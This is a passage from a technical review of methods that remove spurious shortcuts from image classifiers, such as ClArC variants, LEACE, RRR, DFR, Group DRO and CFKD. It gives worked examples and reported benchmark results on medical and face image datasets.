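Iterative nullspace projection fits a linear classifier to detect the artifact, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats both steps until a new classifier can no longer detect the artifact. This removes traces that a single projection leaves behind, but each round removes another direction that may also encode valid features. Bareeva and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues showing that the method can erase features the task needs.

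Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) calculates its correction in a single step and changes the activations as little as possible. For one artifact that is either present or absent, the correction at a layer is

$$a' = a - p\,w^\top(a - \bar a)$$

Here *p* is the Pattern-CAV, *ā* is the average of all activations, and *w* is the weight vector of a linear classifier fitted by least squares, scaled so that *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*p* = 1. The classifier's weights measure how much of the artifact is present, and the Pattern-CAV gives the direction to subtract.

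The six images show how the methods differ.

| Method | Clean images | Biased images |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) |
| P-ClArC along (1, 0) | (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) | (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) |
| P-ClArC along (1, −1) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5), (2.5, 2.5), (3.5, 3.5) |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
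| LEACE | (1.5, 1), (2.5, 2), (3.5, 3) | (1.5, 1), (2.5, 2), (3.5, 3) |

LEACE removes the artifact and preserves the lighting differences in both neurons. Nullspace projection also removes the artifact, but in a two-neuron layer, two rounds remove everything else too. Real layers have hundreds of neurons, so the loss is usually smaller. P-ClArC along (1, −1) leaves clean images unchanged but doesn't fully correct the biased ones.

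LEACE also guarantees that, on the images used to fit it, no linear classifier can tell biased from clean with a lower loss than one that gives every image the same score. This holds for the usual training losses, including those of support vector machines and logistic regression. The correction gives the biased and clean images the same average activation, so any linear classifier gives both sets the same average score, and varying the score around that average can't reduce the loss.

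The guarantee may not hold for new images, especially if they contain a different mix of classes. It also doesn't protect valid features if the biased and clean images come from different classes.

SpuFix uses principal component analysis instead of labelled examples of the artifact. The analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and a person decides which of them represent artifacts. According to Pahde and colleagues, the original search covered only the top 128 components. SpuFix then prevents an artifact's component from counting in favour of the affected class. If the component's value for that class is 3, it becomes 0, while a value of −1 stays the same. This is gentler than P-ClArC, which sets the value to the clean average in both cases. But SpuFix does nothing about an artifact that counts against a class, and a small or rare artifact may not have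 a component of its own.

### Why a non-linear head may still find the artifact

The head can contain many non-linear layers, and LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose a ruler raises one neuron by 1. It also changes a second neuron by +1 if the ruler is light and by −1 if it is dark, while clean images stay at 0. If there are as many light rulers as dark ones, the second neuron has an average of 0 in both sets. P-ClArC along the Pattern-CAV and LEACE both remove the difference in the first neuron and leave the second one alone. A later layer can then calculate

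$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

from the second neuron's value *x*. The result is 1 for every image with a ruler and 0 for every clean image, so the artifact is fully recoverable. Two ordinary neurons and a sum are enough for this calculation.

The correction doesn't change the head, so the head can use any remaining trace of the artifact only if it learned to do so during the original training. A developer can avoid this problem by applying the correction at the last layer before a linear head. But when Bareeva and colleagues applied their corrections after the last convolutional layer, the artifact vectors there overlapped with the directions of whole classes.

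Further training could undo the correction by teaching the head to use the trace. If it changes the layers before the projection, they could also start to represent the artifact along a new direction that the projection doesn't cover. Delzer and Bender therefore recommend freezing those layers and training only the head.

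## How can the classifier be retrained to ignore the artifact?

P-ClArC does not change the head, so a head that never learned a valid rule still lacks one after the correction. Further training can teach it one, but the original images alone are not enough, because the shortcut still gives the right answer on most of them. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) therefore changes the activations the head trains on, while Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) changes the loss.

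### Adding the artifact to every class

A-ClArC, which Anders and colleagues introduced together with P-ClArC, uses the same formula with a different reference point. In place of the clean average, *z*<sub>+</sub> is the average activation of the biased images:

$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z_+$$

With *v* = (0, 1) and *z*<sub>+</sub> = (1, 2), the activation of a clean mole changes from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 2), as if a ruler were beside it. At first, the head tends to classify every such image as a melanoma. But moles and melanomas now have the same value along *v*, so fine-tuning teaches the head to separate the classes by the rest of the activation.

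Delzer and Bender describe a version that changes every activation, while Anders and colleagues changed a random half of them. If every image has the same value along *v*, the classification loss doesn't push the head to reduce its weight on that value. The head could then respond to rulers again if the developer removed the projection after training. If a random half are changed, both values appear in every class, so relying on the difference causes errors. Some correlation remains, however. If 20% of melanomas and no other lesions had a black circle originally, about 60% of melanomas and 50% of the other lesions have one during fine-tuning, which makes the circle a weak sign of melanoma instead of a certain one.

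The layers before the head must stay frozen, as in any further training after P-ClArC, so that *v* continues to represent the artifact. If training moved the response to rulers from the second neuron to the first, A-ClArC would still add (0, 2), which would no longer represent a ruler. Freezing these layers limits the head to the features they already extract.

For some features, it is unclear which images should count as clean. Delzer and Bender's tissue images from one hospital had a pink cast, and those from the other had a purple cast. Adding pink is the same as removing purple, so the distinction between A-ClArC and P-ClArC becomes arbitrary.

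Anders and colleagues first tested the idea without a CAV, on their ten networks for handwritten digits. When every test digit had the artifact's colour, some networks were about 10% accurate, no better than guessing. After fine-tuning with the colour on 20% of the images in every class, all ten were about 99% accurate on the coloured digits, nearly as accurate as on ordinary ones.

They then fine-tuned a VGG16 on 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training without the artifact. When they pasted the artifact itself into the test images, A-ClArC clearly helped with a watermark of Chinese characters on cartons and with the cutting pattern in pictures of jigsaw puzzles. The copy's accuracy collapsed when every test image had the cutting pattern, while A-ClArC kept accuracy at about 50%. A-ClArC made little difference for a watermark on garbage trucks and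 for rounded picture corners, but those artifacts had hardly affected the network to begin with.

When A-ClArC used CAVs instead of pasted artifacts, it was far more accurate than the copy for all four artifacts examined closely. But the tests added the CAV itself to the activations, as did most of the tests of P-ClArC, so the result shows only that the head ignores the vector. For ocarinas, a kind of flute, the relevance maps showed that the network still used part of the coloured pattern it was supposed to ignore, so the vector had apparently not captured the whole pattern.

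### Penalising sensitivity to the artifact

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, proposed RR-ClArC, which leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\nabla g(a)^\top v\bigr)^2$$

*L*<sub>class</sub> is the usual classification loss, *g* is a class score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the concept sensitivity from the TCAV test, so the penalty is large when a small step along the CAV would change the score a lot. The layers before the head stay frozen here too.

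When the head is linear, with *g*(*a*) = *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*a* + *b*, the gradient is *w* for every image and the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(w^\top v)^2$$

A large λ therefore pushes *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*v* towards zero. P-ClArC has a similar effect, because putting its projection before a linear head is equivalent to replacing *w* with

$$w' = (I - vv^\top)\,w$$

and adjusting the constant. The product of *w*′ and *v* is exactly zero.

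Unlike P-ClArC, RR-ClArC also lets the other weights change. Suppose one neuron, with activation *a*<sub>1</sub>, responds to melanomas and another, with activation *a*<sub>2</sub>, responds to rulers. The network classifies an image as melanoma when its score is above zero. The original score is 0.5*a*<sub>1</sub> + 3*a*<sub>2</sub> − 1. P-ClArC changes it to 0.5*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1, while retraining with RR-ClArC might produce 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1.

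| Image | Activation | Original score | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | (1, 1) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Melanoma, clean | (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Mole with ruler | (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Mole, clean | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

After P-ClArC, the network misses every melanoma because its weight on the lesion is too small for the score to reach the threshold without a ruler. Retraining increases that weight.

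The penalty doesn't remove the ruler's weight completely. Its slope, 2λ*w*<sup>⊤</sup>*v*, shrinks with the weight, so training stops where it balances the opposing slope of the classification loss. If that opposing slope has a magnitude of 1, the remaining weight is 0.05 with λ = 10 and 0.0005 with λ = 1,000.

### When the head is not linear

With a non-linear head, the penalty shares a weakness of the TCAV score: it reflects only very small changes in the activation. Let *x* be the activation's value along *v*, and suppose the head calculates

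$$\max(0,\, x-1) - \max(0,\, x-2)$$

This function is 0 for values up to 1, rises to 1 between 1 and 2, and stays at 1 above that. If clean images have *x* = 0 and biased ones have *x* = 3, the gradient and the penalty are zero for all of them, even though the artifact changes the score by 1. Training could produce such a head, since it keeps the shortcut with no penalty. A-ClArC doesn't have this particular problem, because it moves activations the whole distance from clean to biased.

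Before RR-ClArC, Anders and colleagues had raised a related concern about methods that add a penalty on explanations to the loss. Other researchers had shown that one can arbitrarily change a network's relevance maps without changing its predictions. This is one more reason to judge a correction by the classifier's accuracy on images with the artifact.

### Which class scores to penalise

A network with several classes has several scores, and RR-ClArC combines them into one with a list of weights *m*, one for each class. If *S<sub>k</sub>* is the sensitivity of the score for class *k*, the penalty is

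$$\Bigl(\sum_k m_k S_k\Bigr)^2$$

Setting all the weights to 1 can make the sensitivities cancel. If a step along "ruler" raises the melanoma score by 3 and lowers the mole score by 3, the penalty is (3 − 3)² = 0, even though the ruler strongly affects the prediction.

Dreyer and colleagues got better results by randomly setting each weight to 1 or −1 for every image. In the example, the penalty is then 0 when the two weights have the same sign and 36 when they have opposite signs, so it averages 18, which equals 3² + 3². In general, the products of different sensitivities average out to zero, leaving the sum of the squared sensitivities, which is zero only if no class score responds to the artifact.

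A developer can also penalise a single class by giving it a weight of 1 and all the others 0. This is useful when the artifact resembles something the network uses to recognise other classes. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish. Digits also help the network recognise digital clocks and scoreboards. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made the network less accurate on clean pictures from such classes, while RR-ClArC preserved its accuracy when the penalty applied only to "tench". Applying the penalty to all classes did about as much harm as the other two methods.

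Correcting a single class leaves another loophole, because the prediction depends on the differences between scores. For example, a ruler might raise the melanoma score by 3 and leave the mole score unchanged. If only the melanoma score is corrected, the network can avoid the penalty by keeping that score constant and lowering the mole score by 3. The ruler then shifts the prediction towards melanoma as much as before. This workaround is easier with two classes than with 1,000, where nearly all the other scores would have to fall together.

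### Penalising pixels instead of a direction

RR-ClArC adapts an older method from 2017, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which needs no CAV. For each biased image, RRR requires a mask *M* with a value of 1 for every pixel that belongs to the artifact and 0 for the rest. The penalty is

$$\sum_p \left(M_p\,\frac{\partial \log f(x)}{\partial x_p}\right)^2$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's prediction and *x<sub>p</sub>* the value of pixel *p*. Training then reduces the effect of small changes to the artifact's pixels. It can adjust every layer, since there is no vector that has to stay valid.

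A mask doesn't help if the artifact covers the whole image. For example, a network might classify the heart in a two-pixel X-ray by the contrast between one pixel on the heart and one on the lung, with gradients of 2 and −2. Extra brightness raises both pixels equally, so the effects cancel and the output doesn't change. But a mask of the whole image still gives a penalty of 2² + (−2)² = 8, and training would weaken the response to contrast, which the network needs to classify the heart. Penalising only sensitivity in the direction of the brightness change would give (2 − 2)² = 0. Colour shifts cause the same problem, as does a ruler lying across the lesion, on a smaller scale.

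Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four artifacts. They added three themselves by brightening hand X-rays, hiding a text message in the last binary digits of the pixel values of skin photographs, and putting timestamps on ImageNet pictures. The fourth, shirt collars in celebrity portraits, occurred naturally, and the networks used collars as a sign that the person was not blond. The researchers computed Pattern-CAVs at the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned each network for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The table shows percent accuracy on images with the artifact.

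| Network | Artifact | No correction | RRR | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Brightness | 49.8 | 49.8 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| | Hidden message | 34.9 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| | Timestamp | 43.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| | Collar | 82.8 | 91.2 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 46.3 | 47.9 | 70.7 | 57.4 | 74.2 |
| | Hidden message | 56.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
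| | Timestamp | 52.9 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| | Collar | 58.3 | 74.7 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 44.3 | 49.6 | 35.1 | 54.2 | 70.3 |
| | Hidden message | 62.9 | 68.7 | 29.6 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| | Timestamp | 53.2 | 59.1 | 54.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| | Collar | 58.3 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 77.6 |

RR-ClArC was best or tied for best in every row, but its lead over A-ClArC ranged from 0.7 to 17 points. On clean images, its accuracy was within one point of the uncorrected network's in seven of the twelve cases and up to 5.5 points lower in the others. RRR gained at most 5.3 points for brightness, where the mask covered the whole image, but came within two points of RR-ClArC for collars.

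The penalties also add computing time. For VGG16, A-ClArC took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning. RR-ClArC took about 20% longer because it also computes the gradient in the head, and RRR took about 73% longer because it computes the gradient all the way back to the pixels.

### Can a CAV supply the masks?

Drawing masks by hand is slow, but the CAV heatmaps that locate an artifact can replace hand-drawn masks. Pahde and colleagues compared three kinds of mask for RRR: the heatmap itself, a binary mask made from it with Otsu's threshold, and an exact mask of the pixels they had changed. The table shows accuracy on images that all contained the artifact.

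| Network | Artifact | No correction | Heatmap | Yes-or-no mask | Exact mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Black circle | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | Timestamp | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50 | Black circle | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| | Timestamp | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

For VGG16, the computed masks worked nearly as well as the exact ones. This was true even for the black circle, where they covered little more than the border, so penalising the gradient at the border was apparently enough. For ResNet50, the exact masks were five to eight points better, but they still left most of the circle's effect in place.

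### How strong should the penalty be?

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the classifier keeps using the shortcut. As Dreyer and colleagues increased λ, accuracy on images with the artifact rose and then fell. They expect a strong penalty to do harm when the vector is inaccurate or overlaps with useful directions.

A linear head shows how this can happen. Suppose that a ruler's true direction is (0, 1), but the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) because it partly represents melanomas. A very large λ requires 0.6*w*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*w*<sub>2</sub> = 0. The weights (4, −3) satisfy this, but a ruler now lowers the melanoma score. The head can ignore the ruler only if both weights are zero, and then it ignores the lesion neuron too.

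There is no standard value to start from. Pahde and colleagues tried values from 10 to 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> for RR-ClArC and chose the best one for each network on a validation set, a set of images reserved for such choices:

| Network | Skin photographs, black circle | Digestive tract, timestamp | Chest X-rays, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10<sup>10</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> |
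| ResNet50 | 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| ViT | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The table of chosen values includes both the smallest and the largest value tried, so the best value for some networks may lie outside that range. For RRR, the chosen values ran from 500 to 500,000.

Part of this variation may come from differences in scale. If a CAV is a tenth as long, the penalty is a hundredth as large, so λ has to be 100 times larger to have the same effect. The size of the gradients matters in the same way. Delzer and Bender also tried a penalty based on the cosine similarity between the gradient and the CAV, which doesn't depend on the length of either. But a head could lower the similarity just by increasing the gradient in other directions. With a CAV of (0, 1), changing the gradient from (2, 3) to (20, 3) would lower the similarity from 0.83 to 0.15, but a ruler would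 still add just as much to the score.

The validation set has to contain images in which the artifact appears without its usual label, or the label without the artifact. On an ordinary random sample, a classifier that uses the shortcut can score higher than one that ignores it, so a developer who chose λ by accuracy on that sample might keep the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy instead, but most of their validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups. One error on those images lowers the average by 12.5 points, while one error in a group of 98 lowers it by about 0.3. They also had many settings to compare, including the layer, the kind of CAV, λ, the class weights and the number of epochs. A network that is right on half of the images in the two smallest groups has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four validation images correctly. If 100 settings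 each produced such a network and their results were independent, about six would classify all four correctly by chance.

On the symmetric version of Squares, RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 79.6% with the true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, which were almost identical to the true ones. Slightly worse labels can hardly explain a better result, so the difference probably comes from the choice of λ. P-ClArC, which has no λ to choose, changed by only 2.5 points.

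If the collection has too few contradictory images, a developer can make some by pasting the artifact into validation images of the other classes. If the artifact is hard to paste, adding the CAV to the activations is a poor substitute, because a large λ would score well even if the vector pointed in the wrong direction.

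## How well do corrected classifiers perform, and do other methods do better?

Pahde and colleagues corrected the networks they had trained on the three altered image collections. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy when every test image contains the planted artifact, and the second is accuracy on clean images. The mask penalty is RRR with exact masks, which the researchers did not use for brightness.

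| Network | Artifact | No correction | Mask penalty | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Black circle | 0.25 / 0.85 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.64 / 0.82 |
| | Timestamp | 0.67 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
| | Brightness | 0.53 / 0.83 | – | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| ResNet50 | Black circle | 0.28 / 0.87 | 0.51 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
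| | Timestamp | 0.62 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| | Brightness | 0.44 / 0.81 | – | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
| ViT | Black circle | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 0.30 / 0.81 | 0.31 / 0.81 |
| | Timestamp | 0.42 / 0.93 | 0.54 / 0.92 | 0.43 / 0.93 | 0.42 / 0.93 |
| | Brightness | 0.25 / 0.80 | – | 0.32 / 0.80 | 0.31 / 0.80 |

RR-ClArC works very well for ResNet50. Accuracy with the artifact rises from 0.28, 0.62 and 0.44 to 0.76, 0.96 and 0.79, and accuracy on clean images changes by at most one point. The corrected network is nearly as accurate with timestamps and brightness as on clean images, but with the circle it is still ten points worse. Some of that gap may not be due to the shortcut, since the circle also changes what skin is visible. Testing a network trained without circles on the same images would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

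For VGG16, the mask penalty beats RR-ClArC by nine points on the circle and one on the timestamp. P-ClArC helps with every artifact in both convolutional networks but worsens performance on clean images, most of all for VGG16 with the circle. The researchers give no margins of error, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Average accuracy can also hide how much a correction helps. In the heart recordings, adding the constant signal to every test recording lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the network then diagnosed a thickened left ventricle in 43% of the patients who didn't have one. Accuracy apparently averages over all 23 heart conditions, so this many false alarms for one condition lower it by only about two points. The mask penalty reduced the false alarms to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9%, and P-ClArC, which needs no training, to 2%.

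All these results are for planted artifacts, and the study has no correction results for real rulers, band-aids or pacemakers. The researchers also knew which training images contained the planted artifacts, whereas a developer would have to find those images.

### Why did the correction fail for vision transformers?

RR-ClArC reduced the vision transformers' sensitivity along the artifact's vector, which is the measure it optimises, to 0.00 in all three collections. But accuracy on images with the artifact only reached 0.31, 0.42 and 0.31, so the models still relied on the shortcut almost as much as before.

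A stronger penalty would not have helped, because no sensitivity was left to penalise. The artifacts were detectable at the last layer, where CAVs ranked images well by all three. But a CAV that detects an artifact in some images may still fail to capture much of the artifact's effect on others.

I think the most plausible explanation lies in where the vector comes from.

Every training image with a circle was a melanoma, so the vector describes how melanomas with a circle differ from melanomas without one. In the last layer, close to the network's output, a circle may change a mole's activation differently. Suppose it changes a melanoma's activation by (1, 0) and a mole's by (1, 3). The second neuron responds to any image the network treats as a melanoma, so it is already high for real melanomas, and adding a circle raises it only for moles. If the melanoma score is 2*a*<sub>1</sub> + 2*a*<sub>2</sub>,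 a circle raises a mole's score by 8. The CAV is (1, 0), so the penalty removes the first weight and leaves 2*a*<sub>2</sub>. The sensitivity is now zero for every image, but a circle still raises a mole's score by 6.

This explanation assumes that the researchers corrected the transformers at the last layer, where they also analysed them. That would fit their decision to report raw sensitivity for these networks instead of ΔTCAV, which is always 0.5 when only a linear step follows. P-ClArC's results fit too. Removing the vector hardly changed accuracy with or without the artifact, so the vector seems to have captured little of what the network relied on.

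The mask penalty did better, with 0.59 for the circle and 0.54 for the timestamp, although it left some sensitivity along the vector (0.24 and 0.14). The penalty can change every layer, including those where the artifact first enters the computation. CAVs can still help with vision transformers, however. In the earlier comparison of vectors, a Pattern-CAV clearly improved a transformer's accuracy on brightened hand X-rays. A developer who gets a result like the one above could insert the artifact into images of other classes, compare the change in activation with the vector, and try an earlier layer.

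### A comparison with very few images

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under much harsher conditions. Four of their five datasets had symmetric and asymmetric versions, making nine cases with the follicle images. Apart from the follicles, the smallest groups had ten images, eight for training and two for validation. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining. The test sets for the rearranged datasets were far larger, with 1,600 to 20,260 images, so the final scores are more reliable than the validation scores used to choose settings.

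The researchers compared the two ClArC methods with three others that don't use a CAV.

**Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only a network's last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group, so that the artifact doesn't predict the label in that set. It is based on the assumption that a network with a shortcut has also learned the proper features but gives them too little weight in the last layer.

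**Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO)** changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, which a few exceptions hardly affect. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ is the network's weights and *L<sub>g</sub>* is the average loss in group *g*. In practice, each training step uses all the groups but gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. Because networks usually generalise worse from small groups, the method also adds *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to the loss of a group with *n<sub>g</sub>* images, where *C* is a constant. This addition is seven times as large for a group of 8 images as for a group of 392.

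A large network can still meet this goal by memorising the eight exceptions, so Group DRO needs strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay alone does not fix shortcuts. In an experiment on synthetic data, *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that such a penalty can spread the weight across the shortcut and the features correlated with it, so the model keeps using the shortcut.

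**Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** adds new images to the training set:

1. For each image, a generator makes small, realistic changes until the network changes its answer. The result is called a counterfactual.
2. An expert decides whether the image now really belongs to the other class.
3. If it doesn't, the network has responded to something irrelevant, and the image joins the training set under its original label.
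4. The developer retrains the network on the enlarged set.

If the network relies on the watermark to recognise smiles, the generator can change its prediction for an unsmiling face to "smiling" by making the watermark more opaque. The expert sees that the person still isn't smiling. The new image belongs to the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark, which had only ten members. CFKD needs no artifact labels and can add images to a group that has none, whereas neither DFR nor Group DRO can work with an empty group.

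### Which method did best?

The table shows average group accuracy in percent on the test images. All methods except CFKD received the true artifact labels.

| Setting | No correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
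| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

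CFKD performed best in six of the nine settings, RR-ClArC in two and DFR in one. The average gains were 19.4 points for CFKD, 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. When gender was the shortcut for recognizing blond hair, only CFKD made a substantial difference.

The ranking is closer for worst group accuracy, where CFKD came first in four settings and RR-ClArC in three. On symmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC raised worst group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%, while CFKD raised it only to 45.9%.

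Both methods failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9%, but accuracy on the other groups fell enough to lower the average slightly. CFKD did not change average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated tissue images and saw nothing obviously wrong, but only a pathologist could judge them properly. Without that judgement, they did not know which settings to change.

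P-ClArC produced smaller gains but improved the average in every setting. After inserting the projection, the researchers retrained the head for at most 25 epochs, which usually took a minute or two. On Squares, they could plot the network's predictions for every combination of foreground and background brightness. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC corrected the predictions for many of the exceptions without reducing accuracy on typical images, while Group DRO made the network less accurate on some typical images.

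The best layer for P-ClArC was hard to predict. For the background brightness in Squares, it was the first convolutional layer, as expected for such a simple feature. For gender in the asymmetric portraits, the sixth position in the network worked best on the test images, but the first worked best on the validation images, so the researchers ended up with a worse classifier. For the follicles, an SVM's CAV worked best on the validation images but gave 76.6% on the test images, where a Pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have given 81.1%.

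RR-ClArC has more settings and was more sensitive to them. Small changes to them could greatly alter the result, and settings that worked for one version of a dataset could fail on the other. It sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, and each epoch took 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training.

### What happens with SpRAy's labels?

The researchers repeated the comparison using SpRAy's artifact labels wherever these were usable. Each cell shows average group accuracy with the true labels, then with SpRAy's.

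| Setting | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
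| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the symmetric smiling faces, where many of the labels for the small groups were wrong. On the follicles, it scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Wrong labels can distort the vector or mislead the developer about which corrected network is best.

For the smiling faces, the second problem was decisive. Delzer and Bender took the 20 corrected networks with the highest validation scores and measured them all on the test images. The network ranked twelfth on validation did about as well as the best network with true labels. So a vector computed from the faulty labels was good enough for a successful correction, but choosing the network by its validation score led to the wrong one. For the follicles, the validation scores were almost useless for choosing a network.

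SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect on asymmetric Squares, so P-ClArC's nine-point drop there probably also comes from choosing the wrong candidate. Checking a few dozen exceptions by hand and reserving them for validation may therefore help more than finding a better vector.

### How fair was the comparison?

Bender is first author on the paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote a later paper on it. The results may still be right, but a comparison by researchers with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

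More importantly, CFKD's expert was a second network that the researchers had trained on a version of the dataset with equally large groups. It therefore gave CFKD information from images that weren't available to the other methods. CFKD also used the expert's verdicts to decide when to stop training, while the other methods relied on two validation images per small group. CFKD was at a disadvantage in one respect, because generating images took so much computation that the researchers mostly kept its default settings.

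With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, a human expert would have to judge about 4,000, which would take more than five hours at five seconds each. Anyone can see whether a face is smiling, but generated skin lesions are harder to judge. Doctors settle doubtful cases with a biopsy, which isn't possible for a generated lesion.

DFR had the opposite problem. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and reused training images, usually 32 in total. The network had already memorised most of these sets. The slope of the usual classification loss with respect to the correct class's score has a magnitude of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to that class. At *p* = 0.6 the slope is 0.4, but at *p* = 0.999 it is 0.001, and the weights hardly change. DFR did gain ten points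 on the follicle set, which had 372 images for this step, of which the network got only 81.6% right.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, CFKD and DFR both retrained only the last layer, but CFKD reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares and DFR reached 52.1%. This is evidence against their further suggestion that retraining only the last layer may be too restrictive for simple features such as brightness. The last layer evidently received the information it needed, and DFR lacked suitable images.

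The results differ with more data. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) ran DFR and Group DRO on three standard benchmarks with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.1 | 86.3 | 92.2 |
| UrbanCars | Background and a second object | 20.0 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
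| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 44.8 | 87.6 | 89.9 |

On blond hair, DFR doubled the accuracy of the worst group. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric version of the same task, with eight images per group, it lowered that accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. The two studies used different networks as well as different data, so the number of images may not explain the whole difference. But DFR's low rank in the small comparison doesn't carry over to large collections with reliable labels. Alavi didn't test any CAV-based method, so we don't know whether RR-ClArC would still rank first on such collections.

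Alavi also retrained networks on images in which software had replaced the artifact at random, for example by putting each bird in front of a new background. When the edits were exact, worst-group accuracy reached 94.0% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, better than DFR. This is the simplest remedy if a developer can edit the artifact cleanly, which is easy for a timestamp but hard for a pacemaker.

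One of Alavi's experiments is also relevant to RR-ClArC, which freezes the early layers. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artifacts planted in the images. Retraining the whole network on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, because the network had never learned to represent the animals well enough. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer on bird pictures gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network.

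### What happens when there are several shortcuts?

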